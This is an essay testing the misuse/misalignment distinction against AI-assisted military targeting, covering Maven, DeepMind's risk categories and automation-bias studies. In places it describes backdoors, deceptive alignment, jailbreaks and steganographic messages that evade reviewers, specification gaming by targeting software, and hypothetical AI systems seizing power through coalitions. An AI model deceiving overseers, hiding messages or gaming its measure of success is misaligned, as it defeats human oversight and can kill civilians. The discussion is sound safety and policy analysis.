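# Misuse, misalignment and delegated military decisions: does the distinction hold?

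## What are misuse, misalignment and delegated authority?

AI safety researchers commonly divide the harm that AI systems might cause into misuse and misalignment. Misuse is harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to bring about, as when a criminal has a chatbot write malicious software. Misalignment occurs when a system pursues an aim, or acts in a way, that the people it serves did not intend. A developer guards against misuse by controlling who gets access to a system and what it will do for them, and against misalignment by changing how it trains and monitors the system. Delegation means passing a decision, or a step that largely settles it, to another agent or to a system. Armed forces now delegate parts of their targeting and command decisions to software, which makes it harder to tell whether a harm is misuse or misalignment.

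Suppose an army's targeting software lists a warehouse as a probable weapons store and recommends an air strike. The officer on duty reads the summary, sees nothing odd and approves the strike. But displaced families have been living in the warehouse since spring, and the database was last updated in winter. The officer is a poor example of a "bad operator", because she meant to destroy weapons and followed the procedure. Nor does "bad AI" describe the software well, since it had no aim of its own and ranked the building as its makers intended, given the record it had. "Accident" is closer, but it leaves out the staff who let the database go out of date and the commander who wanted the target list cleared by morning.

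### Four kinds of risk

Google DeepMind, one of the large AI developers, uses four headings instead of two. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, wrote mainly about future systems far more capable than targeting software, but they apply the headings to harm from AI in general:

- **Misuse:** a user intentionally uses the system to cause harm, against the intent of the developer.
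- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm, against the intent of the developer.
- **Mistake:** a short run of outputs causes harm that neither the developer nor the user intended, and the system did not know that it would. An AI agent running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance. Google DeepMind (2025), announcing the paper, called this area "accidents".
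- **Structural risk:** harm grows out of the dealings of many people, organisations or systems, and no change to one person's behaviour or to one system would have prevented it. Incentives and competition drive it, and no single agent is at fault.

Soldiers routinely intend harm in war, so the definition of misuse needs an adjustment. In a military setting, misuse has to mean harm that the person has no right to inflict, such as a deliberate attack on civilians.

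A misaligned system must act "knowingly", but Shah and colleagues count a system as knowing anything contained in its internal workings or training, including a bias that it could not put into words. The condition therefore requires much less than a guilty mind. They say that harm from such a source has an intrinsic reason. Lending software that marks down minority applicants is misaligned in this sense. Harm has an extrinsic reason when it comes from circumstances the system had no information about. For example, a chatbot makes a mistake if it jokes about death to a user without having been told that the user is at a funeral.

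On this test the warehouse strike was a mistake, because the software never received the news about the families. If training had instead left the software with a tendency to treat any building with lorry traffic at night as a weapons store, the same recommendation would count as misalignment, and the officer would have had no way to tell the difference. If she had known about the families and approved the strike because of them, it would have been misuse. If two rival armies had each cut their checking time to keep pace with the other, the strike would also have involved structural risk.

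Shah and colleagues say that the four areas overlap and leave gaps, and that they grouped harms by the kind of remedy each needs. Some researchers want to drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment altogether. Shah and colleagues also set aside mistakes and structural risks, reasoning that ordinary safety engineering should keep a mistake from doing severe harm. By "severe" they mean harm on a scale that damages humanity, which is far more than a strike on one warehouse, so their reason for setting mistakes aside has little bearing on targeting. They do name military applications as one of two settings where a severe mistake is most plausible, since competition may push armed forces to deploy AI despite the risks.

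### Principals

DeepMind's definitions depend on whether an action matches the developer's intent. That is a natural choice for a company writing about its own products, but the developer is only one of the parties on whose behalf a system may act. Such a party is called a *principal*, as a client is the principal of a lawyer. A military system has several principals. The operator uses the system and wants a particular task done. The commander sets the objective and is responsible for the result. The state pays for the system, and its laws and policies bind both operator and commander. The developer determines what the system can do and often, by contract, what customers may do with it.

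The "developer" of a military AI system may be more than one organization. One example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for targeting. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, the data company Palantir integrates the software, a government agency produced computer-vision models for it, and the AI company Anthropic supplied the language model, Claude.

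These principals can want different things. According to CSIS, the Pentagon demanded a contract in 2026 allowing "any lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop terms restricting the model's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department was close to ending its use of Anthropic's models for classified work.

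Suppose the Pentagon had put Claude into a fully autonomous weapon despite the developer's prohibition, and the weapon had hit a lawful target. Under a literal reading of DeepMind's definition, this would be misuse, because the user intended harm and the developer had not allowed the use. The state would consider it ordinary use. The same strike with a model whose developer had accepted "any lawful use" would not be misuse on either view. An allegation of misuse or misalignment is therefore incomplete without specifying which principal's intent the action went against.

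### Degrees of delegation

The amount of authority a military force delegates to a system varies a good deal. People usually describe it by the human's position relative to a "loop" of decision and action. A human *in* the loop must approve before the system can act. A human *on* the loop watches and can stop it. A human *out* of the loop does neither once the system is running.

| What the system does | What the person does | Position of the person | Pentagon's term for a weapon of this kind |
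|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts data, for example by flagging vehicles in video | Interprets the results and chooses targets | In the loop | None |
| Recommends a target or a course of action | Accepts or rejects it | In the loop | Semi-autonomous, if the weapon engages only what the operator selected |
| Acts unless vetoed | Supervises and can override | On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Acts alone | Activates it | Out of the loop | Autonomous |

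A decision-support system performs the tasks in the first two rows. It analyses data and recommends actions, which a person then accepts or rejects.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches the academic terms to the official ones. The Pentagon distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by how targets are selected. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, while a semi-autonomous weapon can engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator's power to veto does not make an autonomous weapon semi-autonomous. The full definition, which Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* reproduces, includes operator-supervised weapons among autonomous weapons.

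The degree of delegation depends on operating procedures as well as engineering. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final decision on each target, which puts a person in the loop. Whoever writes the operating procedure therefore determines how much the machine decides, possibly months before a strike and far from where it happens.

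US policy leaves that choice fairly open. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, pointed out that no rule requires a human in the loop, though officials often cite one. The governing directive, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has no agreed definition. As its title suggests, the directive covers weapon systems, so it applies little to software that only advises, such as a program that ranks targets for a person. A House bill would fill part of the gap by requiring guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

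In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that opens the way to using more AI to designate targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026). The article is based on documents that the news agency Bloomberg had seen.

One proposal is to set the degree separately for each function. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the US National Defense University, proposes giving systems more latitude in gathering and classifying data, but requiring immediate human approval for designating and engaging targets. This is sensible, but it would have allowed the warehouse strike, because a person approved the target. The earlier classification determined the outcome, and the proposal gives the software more latitude at that stage.

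### The targeting cycle and the Maven Smart System

The targeting cycle, or "kill chain", is the series of steps from finding and identifying a target to approving, striking and assessing it. The Maven Smart System now supports all of these steps for US forces. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has said the work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to another by hand.

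Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quoted a senior official as saying that the number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began. Stanley said at the same event that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. CSIS reports that in an earlier series of exercises, an Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war cell with more than 2,000. These figures measure speed and volume. CSIS also writes that Maven speeds up decisions without loss of rigour or judgment, but it gives no error rate to support this.

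States divide the cycle in different ways. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, uses six stages in *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, its fictional account of one strike. Maven's functions fit these stages reasonably well.

The first stage is **data collection**. Maven draws on drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024, the US command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, recalled that analysts spent about 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it before such tools existed.

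In the second stage, **surveillance**, computer-vision models search live video for possible targets and mark each with a yellow box on the user's screen. Analysts are supposed to check these labels, and the software makes checking quick. In the Airwars story, the system also intercepts and translates a text message, and the analyst has to trust the translation because the duty translator is unavailable. This must happen in many real operations too.

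**Identification**, which comes third, means deciding whether a person or object is a lawful target. In the story, software scores residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy force, and classifies anyone at seven or above as a member. When a man scores seven, the analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the classification. CSIS mentions no such score in Maven, but it describes language models that look for patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts interpret what an adversary intends, so there too the software provides some of the interpretation as well as the data.

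The fourth stage is **selection and approval**. A Maven user picks a detected target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user can compare these options by time to strike, distance and fuel. Officials are referring to this stage when they say that people remain in charge. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions", CNN reported in a story carried by ABC 17 News. CNN also reported that the law makes commanders responsible for such decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the chain AI may be used. The person who approves a strike works from material that software has filtered, labelled and ranked, and may rely on it more than its accuracy warrants, a tendency known as automation bias.

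For the **strike**, the user sends the order from the same interface. In the last stage, **assessment**, the user watches the effects through surveillance feeds. An error can survive this stage too. If the team reviewing the warehouse strike sees a collapsed roof and records that a weapons store was destroyed, the false entry goes into the data used to start the next cycle.

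## Why do some researchers want to drop the distinction, and what is said for keeping it?

The false entry about the warehouse may lead another officer to approve another bad strike, and the inquiry would probably start with that officer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to looking for causes this way. At the time, writers on AI policy usually sorted the risks into misuse and accident. "Accident" meant any harm from a system behaving in a way that nobody intended, including both misalignment and mistakes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add a third perspective. Later critics went further, and some asked people to stop using the two categories.

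### Causes before the last decision

People who call a harm misuse look for the person who misused the technology, while those who call it an accident look for the system that misbehaved or the engineer who should have been more careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that all of these come at the last step of a causal chain that is often much longer and includes incentives that affect everyone involved. In many situations the risk would have been about the same if one person had behaved better, because the next person would have faced the same pressure. So punishing a culprit or repairing a system may leave most of the risk in place. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

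Their main example is the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but a better one would not have saved the victim. Investigators later found that the car had detected the pedestrian early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had deliberately switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

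Harm can also occur without malice or malfunction. Some historians hold that Europe's railways contributed to the First World War, even though the trains ran as their builders intended, because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Zwetsloot and Dafoe see a similar danger in AI that helps a state find its rival's hidden nuclear forces. The rival might strike first in a crisis for fear of losing those forces, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who knew that autonomous weapons carried a serious risk of accidents and thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

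All this shows that misuse and accident don't cover every risk, but the two categories can still be useful. Somebody at Uber did switch off the brake, and a rule against doing so might have saved a life. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, therefore treats structure as a perspective on any risk instead of a separate class of risks. On this view, the Uber crash involves both incompetence and bad incentives, and it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is "structural".

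DeepMind nevertheless gave structural risk a separate heading in a paper that Dafoe co-wrote. Shah and colleagues distinguish it from mistakes partly because a structural cause operates for long enough to give people, in principle, plenty of time to counteract it. This fits targeting badly, because although competition between armies may build up over years, an officer with three minutes to approve a strike feels its effect at once. On Whittlestone's version, which works better here, competition helps to explain why the officer has only three minutes, and the strike itself may still be misuse, misalignment or a mistake.

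### Harm that somebody accepts

Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, defines the categories by who wanted the bad outcome. In misuse the people involved wanted it, in misalignment the AI wanted it and its creators did not, and in an accident it happened through error although those in power did not want it. She then describes a case that she thinks fits all three:

1. Bob can buy an AI system that plans business strategy. With it his business will thrive, and without it he will struggle.
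2. Such systems gradually gather resources and influence for themselves. All they really want is for certain businesses to succeed in name.
3. Bob suspects that they will control everything within several hundred years, but he cares more about his business than about the distant future.
4. Bob and many others buy the systems, and the future becomes worthless to everybody else.

This looks like misalignment because the outcome served the systems' goals, but it also looks like misuse because it happened only because people like Bob knowingly chose it. The legislators and manufacturers who left the decision to Bob may have done so by accident. Grace concludes that outcomes depend on how several parties' choices interact, so there may be no single party whose values explain them. She considers this a natural way for things to go wrong in an economy, not a rare exception.

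One reply is that if the disaster needs both a selfish Bob and a misaligned system, removing either would prevent it. A system that really served Bob would leave him in control of its resources, and a Bob who cared about other people would not buy a misaligned one. On this view, the two labels mark two places to intervene, so a case that fits both offers two chances to prevent the disaster. This reply works for a single Bob, but with thousands of competing businesses, one owner's scruples change very little. Somebody would have to impose a rule on all of them, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe would expect.

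Grace's argument also depends on stretching the word "wanted". Bob does not want a worthless future, but he accepts one to get something else. Commanders are often in a similar position. Suppose a brigade commander adopts software that finds more rocket launchers but sometimes marks a farmer's lorry as one. This benefits the commander's own troops but endangers the farmers. The decision was about how many farmers' deaths to risk, so it does not help to ask whether the commander wanted them.

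Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, centres his argument on that kind of decision. ("X-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction.) He expects the danger to come mostly from people who deploy AI recklessly and leave others to suffer the harm, as with climate change. He says that calling the result an accident excuses people who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. Calling it misuse implies that they meant to cause the disaster, but he argues that almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Most people are merely selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit, and we overlook them if we treat accident and misuse as the only two options.

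Several replies were about the word "accident". Rohin Shah, later the lead author of DeepMind's paper, noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural" was more forgiving, since it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point and added that he mainly objected to offering "accident" and "misuse" as the only options. The replies don't refute that objection. Sebastian Farquhar, another co-author of DeepMind's paper, thought Krueger was describing negligent but unintended harm, which lies between accident and misuse.

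Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended the distinction in the same discussion. He asked people to imagine that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities or better, kills everyone, and to consider whether the people who turned it on wanted that to happen. Byrnes finds that newcomers keep assuming they did, because a villain with a powerful tool seems more realistic to them than a machine that nobody can control. A commenter with the username lc had the same difficulty and asked Krueger what words to use instead. Krueger advised spelling out the scenario each time. This is good advice for a long paper, but a safety researcher who has two minutes with a politician needs a short phrase.

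Rob Bensinger restated the test in terms of what the developers intended and added a rule for mixed cases. If someone tries to become a dictator with AI and loses control of it, Bensinger counts the result as an accident, because what the person wanted makes no difference once they cannot achieve it. That rule is reasonable when everyone dies either way, but it is too coarse for targeting. If a commander tries to kill one group of civilians and faulty software kills another group instead, the commander is still a danger to the first group. The test also treats a careful officer and a reckless one alike, since neither intended the harm.

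Byrnes gave a military example that the test cannot handle. Generals in two countries each tell an AGI to win the war, accepting that it will kill enemy soldiers and some bystanders, and the two systems together kill everyone. Byrnes would call this neither an accident nor misuse, and he agreed with Krueger that accident and misuse make a poor dichotomy for extinction risk. But he thought such cases were exceptions that one can usually set aside. Krueger thought they showed more broadly that intentions are "incomplete specifications". A general who asks for victory has not considered most of the ways a machine might achieve it.

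Lawyers already have words for the middle ground. A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists five grades of fault:

- **Intent:** the person aims at the harm.
- **Oblique intent:** the person knows that the harm will follow as a side effect.
- **Recklessness:** the person knows that it may follow.
- **Negligence:** the person does not know but should.
- **Accident:** nobody could have expected the person to know.

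Evan R. Murphy suggested calling the risk from misaligned AI "recklessness" or "gross negligence". Bensinger objected that researchers who do not feel reckless would conclude that the warning was about somebody else. He also worried that people would study the psychology of developers instead of the AI. Both objections seem right, and they are a reason to consider the person's state of mind separately from the system's behaviour.

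### Telling a system to go and act

Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk that he described as a provocation, proposed getting rid of the distinction altogether. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. When an AI system is a tool, a person has to use it at each step to do harm.
2. When it is an agent, misusing it means telling it to go off and do something harmful by itself.
3. From then on, it behaves much as a misaligned agent would. Only the start is different.
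4. The start may not be the main thing to consider when dividing up threats.

The last step in the argument for dropping the distinction is the weakest. A soldier shooting at a hostile drone doesn't need to know whether a person or a fault sent it, but a military prosecutor's case depends mostly on that.

Ngo supports the argument by pairing technical problems in misuse with similar ones in misalignment. Developers look for both *backdoors*, which are secret triggers that someone has planted in a model to change its behaviour, and *deceptive alignment*, in which a model appears to serve its developers while pursuing another goal. In both cases, some inputs may suddenly produce very different behaviour. Ngo also pairs *jailbreaking*, in which a user words a request to get past a model's safeguards, with *steganography*, in which one AI system hides a message to another inside innocent-looking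 text. The table also shows where the work on each pair seems to diverge.

| Problem with people | Problem with systems | Shared work | Where the work diverges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring users | Monitoring models | Keeping logs, flagging suspicious activity | A company can ban a user, but has to repair or withdraw a model |
| Finding a planted backdoor | Finding deceptive alignment | Searching for inputs that change behaviour abruptly | Tighter security can keep out a saboteur, but better training has to prevent the model's own deception |
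| Preventing jailbreaks | Preventing harmful hidden messages | Making a model resist harmful inputs | A reviewer can usually read a jailbreak, but may not notice a hidden message |
| Concentration of power | Rogue AI | Limiting what any one actor can control | Courts can punish people |

DeepMind's plans support Ngo's point about how much work the two problems share. Shah and colleagues use monitoring and access control against both misuse and misalignment. They also describe one of their misalignment tests as an extension of misuse testing. In misuse testing, testers play a malicious user and see how much harm they can do with the model. In the misalignment test, they instead train or instruct the model to attempt harm and see how much it manages to do.

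But they also describe a difference that Ngo's pairs leave out. Misalignment is a property of the model, so in principle developers can find it by examining the model, whereas to find misuse they have to look at how people are using it. Engineers testing targeting software on old satellite images could discover that it takes night-time lorry traffic as a sign of weapons, but no test of the software will show that a colonel using it wants revenge on a village.

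Ngo's argument about governance is stronger. He says the size and type of the actor often matter more than whether the problem is misuse or misalignment. He thinks states have probably built most of the worst bioweapons, but people usually discuss AI-designed bioweapons as misuse by terrorists and conclude that companies should not release powerful models for public download. Someone mainly worried about states might want more open release, because states will have powerful AI whatever companies release, and open models may help others defend themselves. The label "misuse" therefore covers cases that call for opposite policies. Misalignment cases vary as much, since a misaligned model on one server in the Bahamas poses a different problem from one that a major military has deployed widely.

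Ngo proposes replacing the two categories with the *misaligned coalition*, a group of humans and AI systems that tries to seize power illegitimately. Examples range from terrorist groups to law-breaking corporations. The humans may be in charge, or the AI systems, or nobody may know which. Ngo claims that we usually don't need to know, and that we should focus more on the coalition's size. People worried about small coalitions fear that too many actors will get powerful AI, while people worried about large ones fear that too few will control it.

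If an army unit stopped obeying its government and moved towards the capital with its drones, loyal commanders would cut its communications, guard the ammunition depots and shoot down the drones. They would do so whether a rebel colonel was giving the orders or the unit's planning software had deceived the colonel. Ngo seems to be right about this stage.

He is also partly right about prevention. In the comments on *AI-enabled coups*, a post about small groups seizing power with AI, one participant lists measures that should reduce the danger from both human plotters and misaligned AI: testing models for hidden loyalties, protecting them from tampering, and setting clear rules for their use in government and the military. But the participant also guesses that merging AI development into one central project would make a human takeover more likely and a misaligned AI less likely. A government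 considering such a merger has to decide which danger is worse.

Who is in charge matters when the government wants to negotiate. Another comment describes a hypothetical coup leader who believes he is in control while AI systems use him for as long as he is useful. An offer of amnesty might win over a real leader, but it would achieve nothing with a figurehead, and arresting him would leave the AI systems running.

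Ngo's concept of a coalition also covers very little of what happens in targeting. Nobody in the warehouse strike was trying to seize power, and even a commander who deliberately bombs civilians may be obeying a government that already holds it. The concept could replace the distinction in discussions of coups and AI takeover, but it doesn't cover ordinary mistakes or most war crimes.

### Does the remedy depend on the diagnosis?

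In the discussion of Krueger's post, a commenter called zeshen defended the categories by arguing that different kinds of gun death need different remedies. When an actor mistakes a real gun for a prop and kills someone, the remedy is better safety procedures. For school shootings it is better laws and security, and for deaths in war it is better relations between states. Krueger replied that AI is very unlike guns and that he had found the framing counterproductive whenever he saw it in writing. He did not explain why the remedies for AI would not also differ.

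DeepMind groups harms by remedy on the same principle. Shah and colleagues recommend combining the defences for mixed cases, such as a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to steal a copy of it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also sorts risks by who bears primary responsibility, but acknowledges that misuse can lead to misalignment.

The principle holds up fairly well in the military case. The table gives a rough estimate of what five measures would do about four causes of a bad strike.

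| Measure | Commander intends an unlawful strike | Software has learned a fault | Sound software has outdated records | Rival armies keep cutting checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the commander | Works | No effect | No effect | The successor faces the same pressure |
| Retrain the software | No effect, or makes things worse | Works | No effect | No effect |
| Update the records and display their age | Little effect | Little effect | Works | Helps if staff have time to look |
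| Add a second approver with time, separate evidence and the power to refuse | Often works | Often works | Often works | Hard to keep up |
| Agree limits with the rival | No effect | No effect | Little effect | Works if each side can check on the other |

If the software is faulty, removing a malicious commander leaves the fault in every unit that uses it. Retraining the system does not deter a malicious commander, and it may even help one, since Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Neither step corrects out-of-date records, which could lead the army to bomb another warehouse full of families.

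Calling a case misuse does not by itself determine the remedy, however. A developer can guard against hackers by restricting access to approved users, but this does not stop a malicious commander, who is an approved user. To protect civilians from its own officers, an army has to rely on other people who can refuse an order or report it, and on the threat of prosecution.

Ngo's point about shared work still holds for the fourth row. A second approver can stop a bad strike before anyone knows its cause. Investigators often start without knowing the cause, so it makes sense for an army to put general safeguards in place first and choose a specific fix once it knows what went wrong.

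### Four questions for any case

A single label has to describe the person, the machine and the organisation around them at once. Four questions separate these:

1. What did the operator want?
2. What risk did the operator knowingly accept?
3. What was the system pursuing?
4. Who could have checked?

"Operator" here includes a commander who orders others to use the system. Byrnes's test covers what the operator wanted. Krueger's complaint about people who should have known better is the reason to ask about accepted risk. The question about the system distinguishes misalignment from a mistake, and the question about checking covers the incentives and procedures that Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted people to examine.

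For the warehouse strike, the first three answers again indicate a mistake, and the fourth points beyond the officer to the database staff and the commander.

In a clear case of misuse, a colonel who wants to punish a village for sheltering insurgents files a false report that its clinic is an enemy headquarters. The targeting software ranks the clinic highly because of the report, and he approves the strike. He intends to kill civilians, not just to risk their deaths. The software was correctly set to find enemy headquarters, and it could not detect that the report was false. An intelligence officer could have asked for a second source, but the strike needed only the colonel's approval. The army should prosecute the colonel and require a second source for such reports, rather than waste money retraining the software.

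In a clear case of misalignment, a developer trains software to recommend weapons stores as targets, and rewards it whenever analysts confirm from the air that a strike destroyed its target. Thin-roofed farm sheds visibly collapse, while concrete bunkers often look intact, so the software learns to recommend sheds and to give them high scores as weapons stores. Shah and colleagues call this *specification gaming*, which means that a system does well on a flawed measure of success without doing what its designers wanted. The software passes its tests because the sheds in the test data did contain weapons. An officer who has seen only the good test results then approves a strike on a shed where a family is sleeping. The officer wanted to destroy weapons and accepted no more risk than usual, but the software was optimizing for confirmed destruction. The developer could have compared its recommendations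 with inspections on the ground, which the officer had no means of doing. The army should withdraw the software from every unit until the developer has retrained it, and disciplining the officer would do no good.

In a hypothetical mixed case, a general has software that identifies troop transports at night. In training, its developers penalised missed transports much more heavily than false alarms, and it learned to label almost any long vehicle as a transport. The developers discover the fault late and warn the general that about one in fifty of the vehicles it labels is a civilian bus. The enemy is moving its forces at night and an offensive begins in a week. The general orders the software into use anyway and gives officers thirty seconds to decide whether to approve each strike. The army carries out 200 strikes and hits several buses.

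The general wanted to hit soldiers, so this is not misuse. The software had learned a fault that its designers did not endorse, so it was misaligned by DeepMind's definition. Bensinger's rule would make the whole affair an accident, but the general had read the warning and accepted the risk. Each strike had a 2 per cent chance of hitting a bus. Over 200 strikes, the expected number of buses hit is four, and the chance of hitting at least one is about 98 per cent if the errors are independent (1 − 0.98<sup>200</sup>). A single strike looks like recklessness at most, but the 200 strikes together come close to oblique intent, because the general could be almost sure that they would hit at least one bus.

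It is fairer to judge the week as a whole, because the general made one decision that covered all 200 strikes. The approving officers could have checked each vehicle if they had been given several minutes and a second sensor, but the general denied them the time. The army would have to both retrain the software and hold the general to account. If it only retrained the software, he could accept the same odds with the next system.

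## Do people defer to automated advice in targeting tasks?

Several minutes and a second sensor would have helped the general's officers save the buses only if they were willing to contradict the software. Legal and ethical scholars often assume that people in this position will go along with the machine until their approval is little more than a rubber stamp. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, thinks they have repeated this so often that it may become conventional wisdom before anyone knows whether it is true. Psychologists have found that people sometimes trust machines too much and sometimes too little, and some researchers have recently begun to test which happens in military tasks.

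### Too much trust and too little

In 1996 the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing". People with this bias rely too much on automated advice, taking the machine's answer instead of looking for themselves. Three years later Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor a simulated cockpit. Students with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at monitoring than students with no aid.

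Researchers divide the resulting errors into omission and commission. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, as when an analyst overlooks an ambulance because the software drew no box around it. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when an officer approves a strike on a "missile launcher" although the video shows a crane. The warehouse strike is harder to classify because nothing the officer saw contradicted the software. Whether she trusted it too much therefore depends on how often its records were right.

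Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject automated advice that is more reliable than one's own judgment. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey popularized the idea in a 2015 paper on how people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. But in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people preferred algorithmic to human judgment. They also cite older experiments in which people agreed more with the same argument when it supposedly came from an "expert system" rather than a human, even after they had seen the system err. They are not surprised that studies disagree, because the results depend on who is relying on which advice and for what purpose.

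Both terms imply a comparison between the accuracy of the advice and that of the person's own judgment. Suppose software is right 95 per cent of the time about whether a vehicle is military, an officer working alone is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the software is right about 83 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.20 ÷ (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80)). An officer who always deferred to the software would do better than one who never did, but would still be wrong in about one disagreement in six. A bad strike after an officer deferred is therefore weak evidence of bias, though a one-in-six chance of killing civilians is a good reason to check again before acting.

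### Why a better system may get less scrutiny

People seem to check a system less when they rarely find errors in it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a system that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy makes the bias more likely. This goes a little beyond the review's finding, which compared steady with uneven accuracy, but the mechanism is plausible in either case. An officer who checks 40 recommendations a day will find about four errors a day if one in ten is wrong. If one in a thousand is wrong, the officer will find about one error every 25 days, and a colleague who never checks will seem to perform just as well on nearly every shift.

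More accurate software may still be worth having even if it makes officers more trusting. In an invented example, software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and officers catch 80 of the errors, so 20 bad strikes go ahead. If engineers improve the software so that only ten recommendations are wrong, and the officers become so trusting that they catch just one, nine bad strikes go ahead. That is fewer than half as many, although the officers now contribute almost nothing. But conditions may change, perhaps because the enemy starts using civilian lorries or the database becomes outdated. If the error rate returns to one in ten before the officers notice, they will let 90 bad strikes through. An army therefore cannot judge its human check by the overall error rate while the software is performing well.

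### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

The largest experiment on the subject used an aircraft-recognition task. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They first practised on five pictures with no time limit, and learned after each one whether they were right. They then had ten or seven seconds to identify each of ten harder pictures, in which some of the aircraft's features were partly or wholly hidden.

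In most rounds the participants then received a recommendation and could keep their answer or change it. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the recommendation was right.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was about 20 per cent among those who had the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate what they know. On their reading, complete novices are averse to AI, beginners trust it too much, and experienced people trust it about the right amount.

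It is hard to infer all of that from switching rates, because Horowitz and Kahn treat a rate of 20 per cent as aversion among people with the least AI background and an even lower rate as good judgment among those with the most. They have some separate evidence about accuracy. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with the most AI background used the advice correctly nearly 70 per cent of the time, against about 50 per cent for those with the least. But about three-quarters of the participants scored below 0.31 on a background scale that runs to 1, so the expert end of the curve depends on relatively few people.

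Other results suggest that people's responses to advice depend not only on a general attitude to machines. A well-tested human analyst was the most persuasive adviser, but when the adviser was still in testing, people were more willing to listen to an AI than to a human. Confidence in their own ability also mattered. People who had got every practice picture right changed their answer after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who had got none right.

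In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The researchers thought cadets might rely on a machine more, because cadets expect to fight at high speed and may lack the technical knowledge to see its limits, or less, because their training in military technology might make them more careful.

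The cadets did follow bad advice less often than the civilians. The paper contains two sets of overall switching rates, and in both the cadets' rate is around three-fifths of the civilians'. The rates in its main text are 6.5 per cent for cadets and 11.6 per cent for civilians. The table uses the rates from the paper's descriptive statistics, which are roughly twice as high.

| Result | Civilians | West Point cadets |
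|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after advice from any adviser | 23% | 14% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easy rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not switch to right AI advice, as a share of the same rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |
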